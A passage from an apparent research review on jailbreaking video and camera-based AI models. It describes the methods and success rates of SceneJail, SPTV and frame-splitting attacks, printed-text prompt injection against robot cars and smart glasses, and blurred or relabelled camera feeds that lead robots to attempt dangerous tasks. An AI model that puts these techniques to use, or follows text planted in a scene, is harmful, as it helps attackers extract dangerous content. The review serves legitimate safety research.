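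To test whether video itself causes jailbreaks to succeed, researchers have to send the same content both as video and as still images, because high success rates alone don't show that video is the cause. Three teams have done this. Wang, He and colleagues repeated one FigStep picture four times to make a video. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Jail*, did much the same with a five-second video, using 750 requests from the HADES test set. Kang and colleagues took videos made of four different clips and sent their 32 frames either as a video or as separate pictures.

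| Comparison | Model | Still | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture, repeated (Wang, He and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.7% | 29.4% |
| | GPT-4.1-nano | 22.5% | 28.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.4% | 15.6% |
| One picture, repeated (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.7% | 77.9% |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 10.1% | 24.9% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.9% | 18.4% |
| The same 32 frames (Kang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.5% | 80.3% |
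| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.0% | 73.2% |
| | InternVL3.5-8B | 46.7% | 65.3% |
| | LLaVA-Video-7B | 32.8% | 50.7% |

Kang and colleagues ran the cleanest test, because the model receives identical frames in both conditions, and they found the largest gap, 15 to 30 points. Open models therefore seem less well defended against attacks through video, probably because safety training has covered video less.

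The gap is much smaller in the commercial models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it is two answers out of 160. When Chen and colleagues used a different set of 500 requests, both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were slightly safer with video. Kang and colleagues ran their frame-for-frame comparison only on open models, so a commercial model might still do worse on it.

The distinction matters for live calls because it is unclear whether Google's Live models treat incoming frames as video or as single images. If they treat them as images, the "still" column is the better guide, and the extra weakness may not apply.

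#### Changing frames

Kang and colleagues and Wang, He and colleagues both concluded that videos with varied content are more dangerous than repetitive ones, but the data support this less clearly than the papers suggest. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, going from one clip to four different clips raised the attack success rate from 69% to 80%, which fits their conclusion. On the other three models in Kang and colleagues' controlled comparison, it rose by only about one point, while showing the same clip four times lowered it by 18 to 22 points compared with showing it once. Variety can't be the main explanation on those three models, because a single clip, which has no variety, did nearly as well as four different ones. Repetition seems to make those models more cautious, or perhaps just worse at the task.

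Wang, He and colleagues built an attack from "safety-proximal typographic videos" (SPTV), which show a different rewording of the same request in each frame. They used a separate vision encoder to select the rewordings whose pictures most resemble pictures of harmless questions. Averaged over five models, SPTV worked on 36.4% of requests, compared with 28.6% for a repeated FigStep picture.

The supplement to *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* separates the two ingredients on Qwen2.5-VL. The repeated picture worked on 25.0% of requests, randomly chosen rewordings on 35.6% and the selected ones on 38.8%, so most of the gain came without the elaborate selection. But SPTV also has its own typed instruction, which may account for some of the 10.6-point difference between the repeated picture and the random rewordings.

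The advantage also shrinks with a different judge. The main results rely on Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On Qwen2.5-VL, SPTV beat the repeated picture by 7.7 points with Llama Guard as the judge but by only 1.9 with GPT-4o-mini. SPTV may well be the better attack, since it led with both judges, but a two-point lead would be weak support for a theory about changing frames.

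### The same request in another scene

On a video call, the assistant sees the user's surroundings as well as the object being shown. Chen and colleagues studied whether the surroundings of a written request affect the answer. In their attack, SceneJail, a language model chooses or invents a scene in which text would naturally appear. A video generator produces the scene, and software places the request, word for word, on a suitable surface. A typed instruction then directs the target model to the text without repeating it. If the target model refuses, the program tries another instruction. After several failures, it tries another scene, up to a total of 25 attempts.

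SceneJail succeeded on 91.5% of the HADES requests, averaged over six open and two commercial models. The best earlier attack, SPTV, succeeded on 62.4%. On SafeBench, the 500-request set that came with FigStep, SceneJail succeeded on 78.9% of requests, compared with 44.0% for the best earlier attack. It succeeded on 82% of HADES requests against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 86% against GPT-4.1, where no earlier attack had passed 44%.

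These margins are not a fair measure of what the scenes contribute, because SceneJail got more than one attempt and the earlier attacks got only one each. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. SceneJail's later attempts were therefore new combinations of scene and instruction rather than repeats of the same prompt, but they still gave it more chances to succeed. Chen and colleagues also varied the background and the number of attempts on three open models.

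| HADES requests | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white background | 11.6% | 24.9% | 82.0% |
| One matched scene, up to 5 attempts | 85.9% | 78.3% | 70.5% |
| Up to 5 random scenes, up to 25 attempts | 56.8% | 64.7% | 86.3% |
| Up to 5 matched scenes, up to 25 attempts | 94.5% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Best earlier attack, one attempt | 78.5% | 70.5% | 82.0% |

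With a single scene and at most five attempts, SceneJail's lead over the best earlier attack falls to seven or eight points on the two Qwen models. On InternVL3.5-38B, SceneJail does worse than the earlier attack.

Chen and colleagues describe the white-background condition as a control that kept the same search for a good instruction and removed only the scene. But its three rates match, to two decimal places, those for FigStep shown as a video, which had no such search. If the control reuses the FigStep results, the average increase of about 30 points from white background to random scenes combines the effect of the scenery with that of the search's extra attempts.

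Another test kept the matched scenes but used one short, fixed instruction, which worked on 58% of requests on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 63% on Qwen3-VL-32B and 78% on InternVL3.5-38B. The two Qwen rates are so far above the white-background rates that a few extra attempts are unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the scene very probably matters on those models. There is no sign that it matters on InternVL, which already answered four out of five requests on a white background.

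Because the search stops at the first answer that the judge, Llama Guard, classifies as harmful, some of the answers it finds might be false alarms. To check, Chen and colleagues had five people rate each of 300 answers from the three models. By majority vote, the raters found 91% of the answers harmful, while Llama Guard flagged 94%, so false alarms explain little of the result.

#### Splitting the request over time

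A second version of SceneJail spreads the words of the request over successive frames, so that no single frame contains all of it. It did almost as well as the full version, with success rates of 89.4% on HADES and 76.6% on SafeBench. It was also much harder to stop with a filter that checks each frame separately. On the six open models, this filter cut the full version's success rate from 94% to 0.04%, but the split version's only from 91% to 72%.

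This is a problem for any safeguard that inspects camera frames one by one. The near-perfect result against the full version may also be misleading, because blocking every video that contains writing would produce it too. The success rate counts only harmful answers, not how many recipes and street signs the filter would block.

### When laboratories repeat each other's attacks

Chen and colleagues re-ran the earlier attacks on their own requests and models, which gives a rough idea of how well the published rates hold under other conditions. The table lists their averages beside those from the papers that introduced the attacks.

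| Attack | In its own paper | HADES | SafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoJail | 92–97%, by model | 53.3% | 38.9% |
| SPTV | 36.4% | 62.4% | 41.6% |
| Four clips with written request (Kang and colleagues) | 70.3% | 59.4% | 44.0% |
| SceneJail, full version | 91.5% and 78.9% | 91.5% | 78.9% |

VideoJail's rates fell by about half, and SPTV's nearly doubled on HADES. Wang, He and colleagues had even less success with the jigsaw version of Hu and colleagues' attack, which worked on 23% of requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2% on Qwen2-VL-7B. They attributed this to some models being unable to solve the puzzle. The Qwen2-VL figure shows how much success depends on the version of an attack. It doesn't contradict the original 96%, since Hu and colleagues reported jigsaw results for closed models.

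Wang, He and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, but their results differed. In SPTV's own paper, by Wang, He and colleagues, SPTV worked on 37% of requests and a FigStep still picture on 26%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, FigStep did better than SPTV, by 64% to 57% on HADES and by 43% to 39% on SafeBench. Both results may be correct. Wang, He and colleagues limited answers to 200 tokens, which may have cut some off before they became harmful, and they used each model's default sampling settings.

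The requests differ even more. HADES covers violence, harm to animals, financial harm, self-harm and privacy. Wang, He and colleagues drew their 2,000 requests from 16 policy areas, some as mild as unlicensed professional advice. Almost a quarter of Kang and colleagues' 1,460 requests concern legal, financial or medical advice, so an overall rate of 70% on that set includes many answers that would not alarm anyone. But their attack also raised the rates for serious categories. When the request was typed, the rate for illegal activity, averaged over the models, rose from 43% with one clip to 63% with four.

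Kang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score answers from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. On 200 sampled answers, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of ten people, while the people's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with one another. This level of agreement is adequate for comparing versions of an attack within one study, but not for comparing success rates across studies.

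### A system prompt for video

Wang, He and colleagues also wrote a defence against their own attack. FigStep's developers had offered a system prompt that instructs the model to check images for harmful instructions. The new "video-aware system prompt" extends the check to video frames and implied references, and instructs the model to refuse as soon as it finds any. They appear to have tested it on Qwen2.5-VL, since the rates without the defence match those they report for that model.

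| System prompt | FigStep picture | FigStep repeated as video | SPTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 25.0% | 38.8% |
| FigStep's own | 8.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| Video-aware | 0.6% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

A few sentences of instruction in the system prompt stopped nearly all FigStep attacks. They reduced successful SPTV attacks by only a third, and FigStep's own prompt hardly helped against them. The wording of a system prompt can evidently affect whether an attack succeeds, even when the harmful text never appears in the typed conversation.

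The paper and its supplement report no test of how often the new prompt makes the model refuse harmless videos. This is a serious gap for a camera assistant. Someone who asks for help with the label on a bottle of bleach is showing the model text about a dangerous substance, and a model instructed to refuse at the first implied reference to harm might refuse. The tests also used attacks designed without knowledge of the defence.

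SceneJail suggests that a safety instruction can stop most attempts and still fail against an attacker who makes many. When Chen and colleagues put a different safety instruction before each typed prompt, SceneJail's average success rate on the six open models fell from 94% to 45%. The success rates of the single-attempt attacks fell to 14% or less under the same instruction.

### Which models refuse more

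Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of models in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*. They used a benchmark called Trust-videoLLMs to test 23 models, five commercial and 18 open, on 30 tasks with 6,955 videos. One task used four jailbreak methods, including VideoJail and video versions of FigStep. Another asked for descriptions of pornographic, violent or hateful videos. The paper gives refusal rates for six of the models.

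| Model | Refused jailbreaks | Refused to describe explicit videos |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 58.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.1% | 5.8% |
| Oryx1.5-7B | 36.7% | 6.2% |
| LongVA-7B | 26.8% | 12.3% |

The three commercial models refused more often than the three open ones on both tasks. But Claude 4 Sonnet refused far fewer jailbreaks than its predecessor, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer. A low refusal rate also doesn't necessarily mean a high attack success rate, because a model can answer a jailbreak without giving any harmful information.

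Larger models aren't reliably more resistant to jailbreaks either. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave harmful answers more often than the 7-billion-parameter version, and Chen and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the larger model in any of three model families.

The ranking is now mostly of historical interest, since these models date from 2024 and 2025. The SceneJail results show that a commercial model from 2026 can still fail on most requests when the attacker can try repeatedly. None of the studies tested Google's Live models, which may have had different safety training.

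### From a file to a live call

Frame rate is the least important difference between a prepared video file and a camera feed. Wang, He and colleagues made their videos at one frame per second, the most that Google's guide allows for live input, and so did Chen and colleagues. Kang and colleagues used four frames per second, but each of their two-second clips would still provide two frames at the one-frame rate.

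Loss of sharpness is a bigger obstacle. SceneJail's videos measure 832 by 480 pixels, and ROMA, the academic live assistant, would shrink each frame to about a sixth as many pixels. Large, simple lettering would remain legible, but a request written on a page within a larger scene might not. A cluttered background alone seems to do less damage. When Wang, He and colleagues laid their text over ordinary footage, SPTV worked on 39% of requests with solid lettering and 32% with lettering so faint that the footage showed clearly through it. However, those letters were added digitally and stayed perfectly steady, and printed text filmed by a hand-held camera is harder to read.

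Splitting a request over time is even more fragile. If a request has $H$ fragments and the call captures each one legibly with probability $q$, independently of the others, the whole request arrives with probability $q^H$. For five fragments and $q = 0.9$, that is 59%. A caller could show each fragment for longer, but that would give the assistant more time to respond before the request was complete.

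All of the video attacks also came with typed instructions, which a caller would have to speak. The model would then have to connect the spoken instruction with the writing in the video, and a misheard instruction could make the attack fail. But safety training might be weaker for speech than for text, so it is hard to say whether success rates would rise or fall.

Attackers can retry both in the laboratory and on a live call. SceneJail's successful attacks on HADES took only 2.5 attempts on average, but each new scene required a video generator and software to place the text, and a caller would also have to play the result on a screen in front of the phone. Every laboratory attempt began with a clean input, while a second attempt on a live call would follow a conversation in which the assistant had just declined the same request.

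## Experiments with text and objects placed before a camera

Writing shown on a video call has to pass through a lens before it reaches the model, unlike the text in a laboratory's video file. Several teams have filmed or photographed printed text to find out how well attacks work through a camera. Nearly all of them were studying prompt injection by a stranger, not jailbreaks by the user. Their findings on distance, angle and light should also hold for a user who holds up a card, because the camera records the card in the same way as a stranger's sign. Their success rates are a poorer guide to jailbreaks, because a stranger's sign is usually meant to get a wrong answer out of the assistant, whereas a jailbreak has to get an answer that the assistant was trained to refuse for safety reasons.

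### What a camera does to an attack

A phone camera softens edges and adds noise, and compression discards fine detail. The app may then shrink the picture. Suppose it averages each block of $k \times k$ pixels into one, and an attacker has randomly raised or lowered every pixel by $\epsilon$. The change that remains in the averaged pixel has a typical size (standard deviation) of

$$\frac{\epsilon}{k}$$

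Shrinking an image by averaging blocks of four by four pixels reduces changes of four brightness steps out of 255 to one step, which noise and compression can easily obscure. A pen stroke 12 pixels wide is still three pixels wide after the same reduction, and almost as dark as before.

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports that changing each pixel of a clean video file by at most one brightness step led the open model Qwen3-VL to describe a video of a cat as a person pouring liquid into a metal bowl. Changes this small are expected to be lost when a camera films the video, because of how cameras work, but the main camera studies did not test them.

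Bolder optimised patterns can survive being filmed, since an attacker can choose one in which neighbouring pixels change together. In tests for *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), a printed patch cut a robot's average success on three handling tasks from 72% to 23%, even though the researchers varied the camera's distance and viewpoint. But making a robot fail at a task is a much less specific goal than making a model write a particular forbidden answer.

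Text is easier to deliver through a camera. SceneTAP, an early demonstration by Yue Cao and colleagues, plans misleading text whose font, style and placement suit its surroundings. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the text still misled models after it was printed and re-photographed. However, the attacker has to know the user's question in advance. When Ling and colleagues tried SceneTAP and two similar attacks on other questions, success rates fell sharply.

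### Printed instructions in front of a moving car

Ling and colleagues wanted an attack that works whatever the user asks. They had a language model write about a hundred candidate instructions, placed each one in $K$ simulated pictures and measured how well an open model could read it back:

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{b}\log p_j(x^*_b \mid x_{<b})$$

Here $x^*_b$ is the true token at position $b$, and $x_{<b}$ is what the model has read so far. A low score means the text is easy to read. The researchers printed the text with the lowest score and put it where a separate vision model's attention was highest.

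The text also addressed the assistant by name. In a small preliminary test, four assistants had to count the stoplights in a picture that contained a planted instruction. Two obeyed when the instruction named nobody, none obeyed when it used someone else's name, and all four obeyed when it used the name the researchers had given them. Consumer assistants have well-known names, so an attacker would have little trouble using the right one.

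In the physical tests, a small car sent its camera pictures in real time to a server, where a model chose driving commands. This is closer to a live call than a recorded clip is, although the instructions to the model were typed. Ling and colleagues tested six models from the GPT-4, early Gemini, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2 families, all now old. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the word specified in the planted text, which happened 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. The container that carried the text can't explain this by itself, because one of three texts tried on it in the same place never worked.

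The table averages the results over the six models and adds ten volunteers' ratings of how readable the text was, from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Average success | Range across models | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 93% | 81–99% | 5 |
| 3 metres | 77% | 50–89% | 4 |
| 5 metres | 23% | 5–36% | 2 |
| Seen straight on | 92% | 67–99% | 5 |
| Seen at 45° | 71% | 53–82% | 4 |
| Seen at 60° | 15% | 3–31% | 3 |
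| Strong motion blur | 41% | 25–55% | 2 |
| Daytime | 91% | 61–100% | 5 |
| Night | 86% | 55–97% | 3 |

The attack generally works when the text is legible and succeeds less often as the text becomes harder to read. However, how well people can read the text only roughly predicts success. The volunteers gave the night pictures and the 60° pictures the same rating, yet the attack succeeded 86% of the time with one set and 15% with the other.

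Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to viewing angle. That description holds up to 20° but clearly fails at 60°. Their simulations overestimated the attack's success at 60°, putting it at 41% in a simulated city and 54% in simulated interiors.

Other robot tests had similar results. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz tested misleading signs on a real robotic car for *CHAI*, and the university's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) reports that the signs worked in both good and bad lighting. In Singapore, four researchers put printed sheets in view of a robot arm's camera in 5,670 trials with three models. Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) reports high success rates for some sheets that were written as messages from someone in charge or directly contradicted the robot's orders.

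### Photographs from smart glasses

A camera worn on the face captures roughly what a caller's phone would. For *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) printed malicious text, placed it in real indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses. They gave the photographs to 12 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen. They used the glasses only as a camera and did not test Meta's own assistant.

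Averaged over the 12 models, the success rate fell from 27% at one metre to 13% at two and a half. Dim light and a 45° view each lowered it by only three or four percentage points. Distance therefore mattered most in this study too, but the rates were far below those in the car study. Both studies tested GPT-4o. At one metre, the planted text controlled it 93% of the time in the car study and 26% in the glasses photographs. At two metres, the figures were 91% and 5%.

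Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Ling and colleagues checked whether the answer contained a particular word. Li and colleagues had a language model judge whether the answer served the attacker's purpose, and an answer that gave the wrong direction but attributed it to the sign did not count as a success. The size of the print, the tasks and the use of the assistant's name may also have contributed. The text evidently has to be legible for this kind of attack to work, but legibility doesn't determine how often the model follows it.

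Li and colleagues then used the bright photographs taken from within two metres to compare six aims a stranger might have. They also tested a filter called TaCo-Guard, which uses a text-recognition program to find writing in the picture and a small language model to score how likely each piece is to be a hostile instruction. The filter blurs the high-scoring pieces before the assistant's model receives the picture. The rates below are again averages over the 12 models.

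| Aim of the planted text | No filter | With TaCo-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a hazard safe | 49% | 8% |
| Give a wrong direction | 37% | 3% |
| Stop the assistant doing its task | 34% | 4% |
| Describe a person negatively | 25% | 3% |
| Report an event negatively | 12% | 2% |
| Use offensive language | 7% | 0% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest open model in the test, followed the text every time on the first three aims. Gemini 3 Flash never called a hazard safe but described people negatively in 92% of cases. Most of the rates differ by multiples of about four percentage points, which suggests roughly 26 photographs per aim, so small differences mean little. The abstract gives 60% as the highest real-world success rate, which conflicts with several 100% results in the detailed figures.

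Li and colleagues expect TaCo-Guard to do little harm to ordinary use because it blurs only suspicious text, but they warn that a stricter version could remove useful information. They also built a second prototype that corrects the picture inside the model. It compares the vectors from the original and filtered pictures and moves those that differ unusually towards the filtered version. On Llama 3.2 11B, it cut wrong directions from 35% to 8%. The operator needs access to the model's internals, and the method depends on the filter to produce the clean picture.

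### A card in the user's own hand

A user can jailbreak the assistant through the camera much more easily than a stranger can. He can write in letters as large as he likes, hold the card straight and close, and try again if the picture blurs. He doesn't need the foreign languages or fluorescent ink that Li and colleagues tried to keep the user from noticing the text. He also knows what the question will be, so SceneTAP's main limitation doesn't apply. A second phone would probably work as well as a card, since text on a screen worked 98% of the time on five of the six models that Ling and colleagues tested, though only 5% of the time on the sixth, a Llama model.

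Having to film a picture is unlikely to stop an attacker, who can hold it close to his own phone. As a clean image file, FigStep's picture of a written list worked on 14% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. If it worked equally well when filmed from one metre, and its success rate then fell with distance as it did for the signs in front of the car, it would still work about 14% of the time at two metres, but less than 4% at five.

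The content of the card's request is a bigger obstacle. Safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse to give wrong directions, such as telling someone to turn right when the exit is on the left. Of the six aims in the glasses study, offensive language comes closest to a jailbreak, and it had the lowest success rate. Eight of the 12 models never produced it. A high injection rate therefore shows that a model reads text in the scene and is influenced by it, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would explain how to make a weapon because a card asked it to.

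Defences against strangers may not work against users either. TaCo-Guard looks for text that tries to take over the assistant, so it might give a low score to a forbidden question in plain words. The user can also tell the assistant aloud to answer what is on the card, making it clear that the request is the user's. This might make the assistant more willing to treat the text as an instruction, or it might make the request easier to recognise and refuse. Filming the same card with and without the spoken sentence would show which effect occurs, but neither study did this.

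### Blurred and altered views

Another way to get past a refusal is to hide the reason for it. Robocurve, a company that tests robots, released an experiment called RoboSpoof in November 2026. ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement, which gives the report's title as *You Can't See Everything: Perceptual Attacks on Embodied AI*. The fullest press account is Antipov's *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (2026).

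Five current models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon) took turns controlling a robot with two arms and three cameras. Each received five dangerous orders, such as stabbing an object that was in fact a baby doll, or pouring a person a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach. The correct response was always to refuse. Robocurve left the real objects in place and changed only the pictures that reached the model. It blurred the pictures in one condition, and in another it replaced the dangerous object with a harmless one, so that the doll appeared as an apple and the bleach had a soft-drink label.

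Each condition had 300 trials, with 12 repeats of each combination. The models attempted the dangerous task in 81 trials (27%) with normal pictures, 263 (88%) with blurred ones and 291 (97%) with altered ones. With blurred pictures, Gemini 4 Argon attempted 45% of the tasks, compared with 97% to 100% for the other models. With altered pictures, Gemini 4 Argon attempted 85%, and the other four almost never refused.

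The 97% figure is the least surprising of these results. A model that sees an apple has no reason to refuse to cut it, so the altered pictures mainly show that refusals depend on what the model perceives. The results with blurred pictures are more worrying. Those pictures lacked evidence of danger but contained no false evidence of safety, and most of the models went ahead without being able to tell what they were handling.

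RoboSpoof's starting rate of 27% depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* covers RoboHarm, a Robocurve test from September 2026 that used unaltered pictures and a partly different set of tasks. Excluding the order to stab a doll, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted the dangerous task in 158 of 160 trials. If RoboSpoof had used those tasks, blur could hardly have raised the rate. RoboSpoof also used another AI model to judge the attempts, and nobody checked where the objects ended up.

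A caller can blur the picture with a fingerprint on the lens or stick a new label on a bottle, while altering the feed digitally would take more skill. A robot can do damage without knowing what it is holding, but a caller who wants harmful advice usually needs the assistant to know what the advice is about. If he hides the fact that a bottle contains bleach, the assistant lacks the information it needs to give a useful answer about bleach. Disguising the object works best when a general instruction becomes dangerous only because of that object, and the caller then learns little that he couldn't have found out by asking about a harmless one.

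Models can also misjudge a scene without any deception. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situation was described in text, but often failed to understand it when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares responses to the same dangerous orders in text, in simulation and on a real robot, and concludes in its subtitle that refusal does not survive robot control.

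### Understanding a hazard or merely refusing

*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) is the only camera study in which the user makes the harmful request aloud. Its benchmark, STOU, pairs 2,902 spoken requests in a synthetic voice with real first-person video clips of three to ten seconds. Some requests would harm the user, some a person in view, and some a person elsewhere, while others name no target. The researchers sampled the video at one frame per second and tested ten models, including a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

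The requests use no jailbreak technique, yet Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave an unsafe answer to 46% of them, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to 87%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the lowest rate, 16%, though it answered in text and Gemini Live in speech. An automated judge classified the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 94% of a sample of 225. Requests involving privacy or psychological harm generally drew more unsafe answers than those involving physical or financial harm. The 46% combines all these types, so it is not the rate at which Gemini Live would help with a weapon. Because all the requests are harmful, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

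To test whether the models understood what they were refusing, Han and colleagues asked them separate questions about what the user meant to do in each request, whether it could cause harm, and who would suffer and how. They then compared the models' responses with reference answers. This test covered nine models that answer in text, so it leaves out Gemini Live. The table shows results for five of them, rounded to whole percentages.

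| Model | Refused and understood | Refused without understanding | Answered despite understanding | Answered without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 73% | 11% | 10% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 7% | 36% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30% | 16% | 18% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 14% | 10% | 33% | 44% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4% | 22% | 9% | 65% |

VITA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused about equally often, but VITA did not understand the request in more than four-fifths of its refusals, compared with about two-fifths for Qwen. A refusal triggered by a suspicious word is easy to bypass by rewording the request. Across the nine models, half of the requests that a model understood still got an unsafe answer. For example, when asked about secretly recording someone, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the invasion of privacy but still suggested places to hide the camera.

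In some of these cases, the model may not have "understood" the danger while it was answering the original request. The follow-up questions are directly about harm, so the answers show only that the model can recognise a danger when prompted to look for one. The difference matters to developers because a model that overlooks the danger may only need a reminder to check for it, while one that recognises the danger and answers anyway needs stronger training to refuse.

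Harm to the user was the hardest kind for the models to recognise. Gemini 3 Flash understood 84% of the requests that threatened another person in view but only 47% of those that threatened the user. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat risks to the user as a personal choice. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the only model they tested for the effect of the user's voice, was no more careful with a child's voice than with an adult's. When the request would have harmed the speaker, it gave unsafe answers to both child voices 81% of the time.

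## Studies of training data and safety fine-tuning

Models may answer requests they can recognise as harmful because they learn about harm and learn to refuse at different stages of training, from very different amounts of data. Researchers have tested this explanation by changing the training and measuring refusals before and after. They mostly used small open models from 2023 and 2024, and tested them with typed requests and prepared pictures, so their results are better evidence of why a video-call assistant might fail than of how often current assistants do.

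### From a text model to a camera assistant

Developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large, varied collection of text. The model gets most of its knowledge from this stage, including what it knows about poisons and burglary, but it doesn't learn to refuse requests. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Safety fine-tuning adds harmful requests paired with refusals. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

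*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually add vision to an open language model. They connect an already trained vision encoder to the language model through a projection layer, which converts the encoder's vectors into input the language model can take. They then fine-tune the language model on tasks such as captioning images and answering questions about them. An audio encoder can be connected in much the same way. The language model has usually had its safety fine-tuning before it receives any images.

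This order matters because of what the later training optimises. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the fine-tuning problem as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log p\,(a_i\mid s_i,u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the safety-trained model, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change fine-tuning makes to them. Each of the $m$ examples has a system prompt $s_i$, a user input $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. The formula rewards only the answers in the new data. If those are all captions and helpful replies, the formula does not penalise a change that also makes the model less likely to refuse a question about weapons.

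### Competing goals and uneven coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes for the failures of safety training. The first, which they called competing objectives, is that training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying safe, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. For example, the attacker can tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Because the phrase is harmless, a model trained to follow instructions tends to write it, and refusals rarely follow such phrases in the pretraining text.

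The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model has abilities in areas where it wasn't trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 could follow instructions in Base64, an ability it probably gained in pretraining, but its safety data probably contained few or no encoded requests.

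The researchers tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety testing, and labelled the answers by hand. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one request and Claude answered none. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests with the agreeable opening, compared with 6% with a neutral greeting instead. Banning the usual phrases of refusal got answers to 25%, and reversing those rules got none. These controls suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the presence of extra text, although 22% is only seven requests.

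Base64 encoding got GPT-4 to answer 34% of the requests when the model also had to encode its answer. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the encoded requests. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack in this way. The same applies to requests made through a camera, since a handwritten request only works on a model that can read handwriting.

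Combined attacks were much more effective. One that exploited both causes worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude, and did about as well on 317 new requests. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from a similar idea, that techniques a model resists individually may succeed together because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

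The two causes remain a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm it only indirectly, because they couldn't inspect or change how OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. The causes are also hard to separate in practice. A story jailbreak gives the model a harmless task that competes with its safety training, but it also puts the request in a form that the safety data may lack. Researchers therefore can't tell from a high success rate alone which cause contributed more.

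### One request, typed, spoken and shown

*From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both causes to models that take pictures as well as text. Suppose a caller asks how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. If he types the question plainly, it resembles many examples in ordinary safety data, and the model will probably refuse. If he speaks it, the result depends on the audio encoder. The model should still refuse if speech produces much the same activity inside it as typed words do.

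If a caller writes a harmful question on a card, the model reads it using an ability it learnt from signs, documents and captions, where the helpful response is to read the words and use them. Unless the safety data also included requests written in pictures, the model may read the card without refusing. If the caller then asks aloud for help with whatever is on the card, the model's goals also compete, because the spoken request is harmless in itself.

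Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this comparison in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and made 11 versions of each. In four versions, the whole request appeared in a single form: typed text, black writing on a white slide, a video of such writing, or synthetic speech. In the others, they split the request between two or three kinds of input. For example, they might type a question about how to make the thing in the picture and put the missing word in the picture.

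The tests covered two open models that accept all these kinds of input. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused over 90% of requests made in any single form, but only about 75% of those split across forms. MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused about half of the split requests. Another language model judged the refusals.

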